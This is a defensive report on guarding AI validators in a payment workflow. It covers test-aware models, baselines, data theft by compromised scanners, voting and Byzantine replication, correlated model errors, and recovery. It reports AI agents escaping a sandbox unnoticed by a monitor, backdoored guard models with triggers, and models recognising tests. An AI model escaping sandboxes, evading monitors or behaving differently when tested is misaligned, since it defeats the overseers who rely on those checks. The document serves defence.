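Laws and colleagues advise auditors to use the same software and public interfaces as other users, to vary the timing and content of their audits, and to avoid anything that marks their accounts. The content of an audit is harder to disguise. Li and colleagues found that which AI model took part in a real conversation explained about 11% of the variation in how much other models thought the conversation resembled a test. Canary invoices written by a language model might therefore have a recognisable style. Old invoices with a few altered details are probably safer.

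AISI has built a tool that imitates a realistic working environment for testing AI agents. In one check, models were barely better than chance at telling its test runs from AISI's real use of a coding agent, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026*. Any remaining awareness that they are being tested would then come from the task itself, since a scenario that invites sabotage can look like a test even in a realistic setting.

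Tests also have to use the same settings as deployment, even if the model can't tell that it is being tested. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that reasons before answering, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A company that tests its guard model with reasoning on, then turns reasoning off to save money, could miss such a change completely.

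The company can check its canaries by training a simple classifier to separate them from real invoices. If the classifier succeeds, the canaries need more work. Even if it fails, the validator may still recognize the canaries from information the classifier did not have, such as the account that sent the request.

### Baselines recorded too late

Suppose an attacker compromises the guard model on 1 March, and the company records the model's reference results on 10 April. Every later test will match the reference. The first alarm may come when the company installs a clean version, because its verdicts will differ from the reference.

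A moving baseline can also hide a gradual change. If the company compares each month with the last and investigates only differences of one percentage point or more, it will never investigate a flag rate that falls by 0.2 points a month, even though the rate falls by 2.4 points over a year. The company can solve this particular problem by also comparing each month with the original results.

A trusted baseline has to come from somewhere the attacker could not reach. The company could use results from a version of the validator that predates the compromise, but it often won't know when the compromise happened. Labels that employees gave to old invoices once the facts were known are better because they do not depend on any version of the validator, but they leave out any fraud that nobody noticed.

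The company also needs to know how small a change its comparison can detect. Kaplan recommends a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model. Any difference should be noise, but the noise can be considerable. Kaplan cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, respectively. The next step is to create changes of known size, which the company could do by slightly loosening the threshold in a spare copy of the guard model, and see which ones the comparison finds. Neither step shows that the model was clean to begin with, since two samples from a model with a backdoor will also agree.

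A validator's baseline can go out of date if the models it checks change, even if nobody has touched the validator. In another AISI experiment, AI agents tried to escape a restricted environment (a sandbox) while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, which made up 64% of all its runs even though its safeguards were switched off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

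After a company upgrades its agent, even an uncompromised validator may miss more than before. If the company upgrades the validator at the same time, it will have trouble telling whether the new agent, the new validator or an attacker is responsible. It is better to upgrade one at a time and rerun the reference tests in between.

### Theft that leaves the verdicts unchanged

Testing a validator's verdicts does not reveal whether it is stealing data. The compromised Trivy scanner returned normal scan results while it stole data, so the company also has to monitor where the validator sends data.

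The guard model in the invoice example receives text from the gateway and returns a label, so it does not need internet access. A firewall can block every connection it tries to open and report the attempt. The gateway needs to reach the model providers, the banking interface and a few internal services, so the company can allow those destinations and block the rest. These restrictions would have hindered the malicious guardrails-ai release, which had to fetch its second program from the attackers' server. The firewall should run on a separate machine, because malware that controls the validator's machine could change the rules of a firewall running on it.

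Permitted connections remain a weak point. The rule library can use all of the gateway's connections unless the company runs it in a separate process. Stolen data sent to a permitted service can look like normal traffic, especially if encryption hides the content. An unusual volume of traffic may reveal the theft of a whole database, but it is unlikely to reveal the theft of an API key, which is too short to add much traffic.

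The company can place a decoy key, a credential with no legitimate use, among the secrets the validator can read. An attempt to use it reveals a theft. But the alarm comes only after the theft, and a thief who never tries that key will not set it off.

### Reviewing consequential decisions

The West Virginia researchers measured cars in ordinary use, and a company can similarly check real decisions. Suppose the invoice company makes 10,000 payments a year, of which 200 exceed $20,000 or go to a new bank account. An employee could confirm each of those 200 before the money leaves, by calling the supplier on a number from the company's own records. This check works even if nobody knows the trigger and the validator can recognise a test.

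The employee who reviews payments needs information from a source other than the gateway. If the review screen shows only the gateway's record, an attacker who controls the gateway can make a fraudulent payment look correct. Employees may also stop checking carefully when almost every payment they review is legitimate.

For the other 9,800 payments, the company could review a random 5% afterwards. A single false approval would then have a 5% chance of being caught. If there were twenty, the review would have a 64% chance of including at least one, but some of the money may be gone by then. Adding up the payments to each recipient would help expose fraud split into a series of small payments. The company will probably have to accept that it can miss an isolated small fraud, and set the $20,000 limit based on how much it can afford to lose.

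Other decisions are hard to measure by size. An AI agent's request to disclose one customer's medical file is no larger than any other request, so the company has to decide in advance which kinds of action always need a second check.

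## Using several validators, and recovering from a compromise

A company that cannot rule out a compromised validator can limit the harm from one by having several validators check the same payment. How much this helps depends on how the company combines their results and whether one attack can compromise them all.

### Three ways to combine verdicts

Suppose the invoice company runs three guard models. Each misses 10% of fraudulent invoices and flags 2% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent.

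Suppose three models each miss 10% of frauds and wrongly flag 2% of harmless invoices, and their errors are independent. If any model can block a payment, a fraud gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. However, a single false alarm holds up a harmless invoice, so the false positive rate rises to 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%.

If the majority decides, a fraud gets through when at least two models miss it:

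3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

The same formula gives a false positive rate of 0.12%.

The third rule, Byzantine agreement, is meant for replicas, which are copies of one program on separate machines. A Byzantine fault is a failure in which a component may behave in any way, including selectively reporting false results. Tolerating f hostile replicas takes 3f + 1 replicas in total, so three replicas cannot tolerate even one hostile member, and the company needs a fourth. Honest replicas all make the same mistakes, so their agreed verdict is only as accurate as a single honest replica's.

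The table also shows what happens if an attacker controls one validator and uses it to approve a fraud or to block a harmless invoice.

| Rule | Frauds missed, all honest | False alarms, all honest | Attacker's fraud gets through | Attacker blocks a harmless invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One validator | 10% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Any of three may block | 0.1% | 5.9% | 1% | 100% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 0.12% | 19% | 4% |
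| Byzantine agreement, four replicas | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2% |

If the attacker controls one of the three models, majority voting lets through 19% of the attacker's frauds, almost twice as many as a single uncompromised model would, because only one of the other two models has to make a mistake. Letting any model block a payment is much safer, although the attacker can then stop every payment, which the company would soon notice.

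All of this assumes an honest vote count. If the gateway counts the votes, an attacker who controls it can ignore the verdicts. The validators could instead sign their verdicts together with the digest of the payment, and the banking interface could check the signatures itself before it pays.

### How Byzantine agreement works

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explain why the number is 3f + 1. Out of n replicas, f may never answer, so the system has to be able to continue after n − f replies. But the silent replicas may be honest and merely slow, in which case f of the replies could be lies. That leaves n − 2f honest replies, which must outnumber the f false ones:

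n − 2f > f, so n > 3f

If one of four replicas is compromised, the system can act on three replies, at least two of which will be correct. With only three replicas, it would have to act on two replies, one of which could be false.

In their method, a request goes through these steps:

1. The client sends the request to one replica, the primary, which passes it to the others.
2. The replicas exchange messages until enough of them agree on the request's place in the order.
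3. Each replica carries out the request and replies directly to the client.
4. The client accepts a result once f + 1 replicas have sent the same one, because at least one of them must be honest.

The order of requests matters whenever a decision depends on earlier decisions. Suppose the daily limit is $10,000 and two payments of $6,000 arrive together. Each replica will approve the payment it processes first and reject the other, so replicas may disagree about which to approve. If the primary misreports the order or stops responding, the other replicas can replace it.

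The replicas also have to be deterministic, meaning that the same request in the same state always produces the same result. A rule library can meet this condition, but a guard model may not.

### SAGA-BFT and SAGA-HYB

Laws and colleagues applied this method to the SAGA Provider, the service that controls which AI agents may contact each other. Their design, SAGA-BFT, uses 3f + 1 copies of the database and 3g + 1 copies of the controller. It prevents attacks on integrity and availability as long as no more than f database copies and g controller copies are compromised. Replication that protects only against crashes needs 2f + 1 copies.

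SAGA-BFT's throughput on the most common requests was only about 1% of unprotected SAGA's. One reason is that every replica has to exchange messages with every other, so the number of messages grows roughly with the square of the number of replicas. The prototype's use of BigchainDB, a database built on blockchain software, probably matters too. Castro and Liskov's replicated file system, by comparison, was only 3% slower than an ordinary one in their benchmark.

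The delay for a single request is easier to accept. In a test with components on several continents, contacting the Provider took about 2.5 seconds with SAGA-BFT and 0.3 seconds without it. The agents' language models ran for 8 to 34 seconds during the same tasks.

SAGA-HYB reserves full protection for chosen users and agents. It divides the registry into shards, each with its own controller and database, and a router sends every request to the right one. Sensitive agents go on shards with Byzantine agreement, and the others rely on monitoring. A compromised controller or database can affect only its own shard. With one fully protected shard out of ten, the average latency was about twice that of ordinary SAGA. The nine faster shards lower that average, but the protected agents still wait about 2.5 seconds. The router is also a new target, because all traffic passes through it.

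#### Replicas can still leak data

Agreement controls what the replicas decide, but each one can still copy the data it reads. Suppose each replica has an independent 1% chance of being hostile. With four replicas, two hostile ones are enough to break the agreement, and the chance of at least two is about 0.06%. The chance that at least one is hostile and can leak data is about 3.9%, compared with 1% for a single server. Castro and Liskov mention secret sharing, which splits data so that no single replica can read it, but this works only for data the service does not have to process.

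### When validators fail together

These calculations assume that one replica's compromise does not make another's more likely. Castro and Liskov recommend that replicas run different software and operating systems and have different passwords and administrators. If all four replicas install the same poisoned release, all four are compromised and their outputs will match.

Buying from different suppliers doesn't guarantee independence. In March 2026, the same group compromised Trivy and KICS, two scanners from different vendors, within four days. Two guard models may also load their weights through the same library, be built on the same base model or be trained on the same poisoned dataset. A company can look for such overlaps by comparing the validators' SBOMs and AI-BOMs.

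#### Independently written programs

Even without an attacker, separate programs can fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson published the classic test of this in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing their work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

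The researchers ran every program on a million random tests. Six programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some students had made the same mistake. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a line by calculating the angle between them, which should be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Students from both universities shared faults, so a common teacher does not explain the result.

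Knight and Leveson caution that the result might not extend to other programs, and that several versions may still be more reliable than one. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

#### Language models

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The overlap was larger for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. Replacing two guard models with more accurate ones could therefore make their errors less independent.

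Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

A φ of 0 means that the models' errors are unrelated, and a φ of 1 means that they always fail together. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their average φ was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above 2.6. People often disagree about the right answer in this test, so the figure may not apply to invoices.

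*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports a closer match to the invoice example. It tested checks on actions proposed by AI agents, including 560 that a check should block. Two of Anthropic's Claude models each missed 10.5% of these 560 actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A rule library missed more on its own, 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the library and one of the Claude models, which is about what independent errors would give.

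This supports, with reservations, the company's existing combination of a rule library and a guard model. Yang's data were not sufficient to establish independence, and nobody was trying to evade the checks. The rule library missed 53% of actions from areas that the rules were not written for. An attacker who knows the rules can also write an action that matches none of them.

Yang also found that a validator's own accuracy is a poor guide to how much it adds to the validators already in use. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule library's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that a panel of three language models had missed. When the company compares candidates for a second validator, it should count how many frauds each candidate catches that the first validator misses.

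#### How much of the gain disappears

The three guard models in the example can show the effect of correlation. Suppose 5% of fraudulent invoices get past all three, perhaps because the models share a base model. Each model also independently misses 5.3% of the remaining fraudulent invoices, so its total miss rate is still 10%. Any two of the models then both miss 5.3% of all fraudulent invoices, close to what Yang measured for the two Claude models.

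| Errors | One model misses | All three miss | Majority misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| Partly shared | 10% | 5.0% | 5.8% |

Letting any one model block a payment cuts missed frauds by a factor of 100 if the models' errors are independent, but only by half if the errors are partly shared. Adding seven more models of the same kind would not bring the miss rate below 5%, but could raise false alarms from 5.9% to 18%.

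Voting can still help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a vote among three AI-written programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes measuring how often validators fail together and choosing the panel accordingly, which is more reliable than counting vendors.

Such measurements cover only ordinary mistakes. If all three guard models inherited a backdoor from the same base model, they could look fairly independent in every test and still all approve an invoice that carries the trigger. A person who phones the supplier does not share that weakness. People's errors also seem less correlated than models'. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three vendors, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

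### Isolating and restoring the validator

When the company learns that a validator is compromised, it should first cut the validator's network connections and stop accepting its verdicts. It should save a copy of the machine and its logs before changing anything else, so it can find out what happened. It may also have to isolate more than the product named in the warning. The Apache Software Foundation's *Initial Report on Trivy Security Incident* (2026) describes how the foundation disabled a group of GitHub actions it had allowed, although only a small number of its projects used the Trivy action.

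Next, the company restores a version it has reason to trust, identified by its digest. The previous version is not always safe, since the attacker may have got in before the first visible sign of compromise. Suppliers can help by naming versions they have checked, as LiteLLM did after the March attack. On 30 March the project also released a new version, 1.83.0, from its rebuilt pipeline.

Replacing the package may leave other malware on the machine. Aqua Security told users to search developers' computers for the separate program that the malicious Trivy scanner had installed. Rebuilding the machine from a clean image is safer than deleting known files.

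With several replicas, the company can restore one at a time while the others keep working. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, Castro and Liskov restore replicas regularly, even if nothing seems wrong, so that an attacker has to compromise more than f replicas within a short period. Restoring a replica does not help if the image used to restore it contains the malware.

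### Replacing secrets and revoking signing keys

The company has to replace every secret that the validator could read, even without evidence of theft. For the gateway, this includes the keys for the model providers and the banking interface. Aqua's list of secrets for Trivy users to replace also includes the private keys of websites.

The Trivy team replaced its credentials around 1 March, but not all at once. *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised*, an entry in the security tracker of the Linux distribution NixOS, explains that this took a few days, during which the attackers could have used a still-valid token to steal the new secrets. The company should therefore revoke all the old secrets together as soon as it has isolated the validator, and give the new ones only to the restored system.

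It should also revoke secrets that the stolen ones could give access to. In March, LiteLLM deleted or replaced "all impacted or adjacent secret keys", according to Dholakia and Jaff.

If the gateway held a key for signing its decisions, everyone who checks those signatures also has to stop accepting the key, except on records that an independent witness logged before the earliest date the key could have been stolen. Customers also need a way to confirm that a replacement key is genuine. LiteLLM did not add the fingerprint of its new image-signing key to its announcement until a week after the October replacement.

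### Re-checking past decisions

Replacing a compromised validator with a clean one leaves the earlier approvals uncorrected, so the company has to review the decisions made between the earliest plausible date of the compromise and the validator's isolation. If the gateway was compromised for six days and the company makes 10,000 payments a year, about 160 payments need a second look, few enough for employees to check them all.

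Changes to stored data should come first, because the restored validator may rely on them. Suppose the compromised gateway replaced a supplier's bank account with the attacker's. The clean rule library would compare each payment with the supplier's file, find matching account numbers, and keep approving payments to the attacker. Laws and colleagues describe a similar problem in SAGA. If a hostile Provider admitted users without checking their identities, the operator may have to verify every user again.

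To recheck the payments, the company can replay the rule library's decisions through a clean copy of the library. A different model or an employee should review the guard model's approvals, since a fresh copy of the same weights may repeat the error. If the compromised component was a scanner, the company should rescan every build the scanner approved. It should also check rejections, because the attacker may have wanted to harm a particular supplier.

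The review will not undo all the damage. A bank may be able to recall a recent payment, but the company cannot make a customer's medical file private again after an agent has disclosed it.

### Whether to stop or continue

While the validator is down, the system can fail closed, blocking everything the validator would have checked, or fail open, letting it through. An attacker who crashes the validator can easily bypass it if the system fails open, or stop the company's work if it fails closed.

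The right choice depends on whether stopping is safe. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system near Gothenburg in which two programs controlled the signals. If their results differed, the signals turned red, because a stopped train is usually safe. An aircraft cannot stop in the air. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, which are movable surfaces on the wings. If the programs kept disagreeing, that system was disconnected, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures.

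Most supplier payments can wait while the validator is down. Suppose a delay costs the company $20 per invoice in late fees and staff time, and 1% of unchecked invoices are fraudulent. The expected loss from paying an unchecked invoice is then 1% of its value, so waiting is cheaper for any invoice above $2,000. The company should set the limit lower if attackers might know that the validator is down, because they would send more fraudulent invoices. Employees can approve urgent payments after calling the supplier.

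If one of the three guard models is down, the company can continue with the other two. Under the rule that any model may block a payment, the share of missed frauds rises from 0.1% to 1% if the models' errors are independent, but only from 5.0% to 5.3% if the errors are partly shared. A group of four replicas loses its protection when one drops out, because the remaining three cannot tolerate a hostile member. The company should hold its largest payments until the fourth replica is back.
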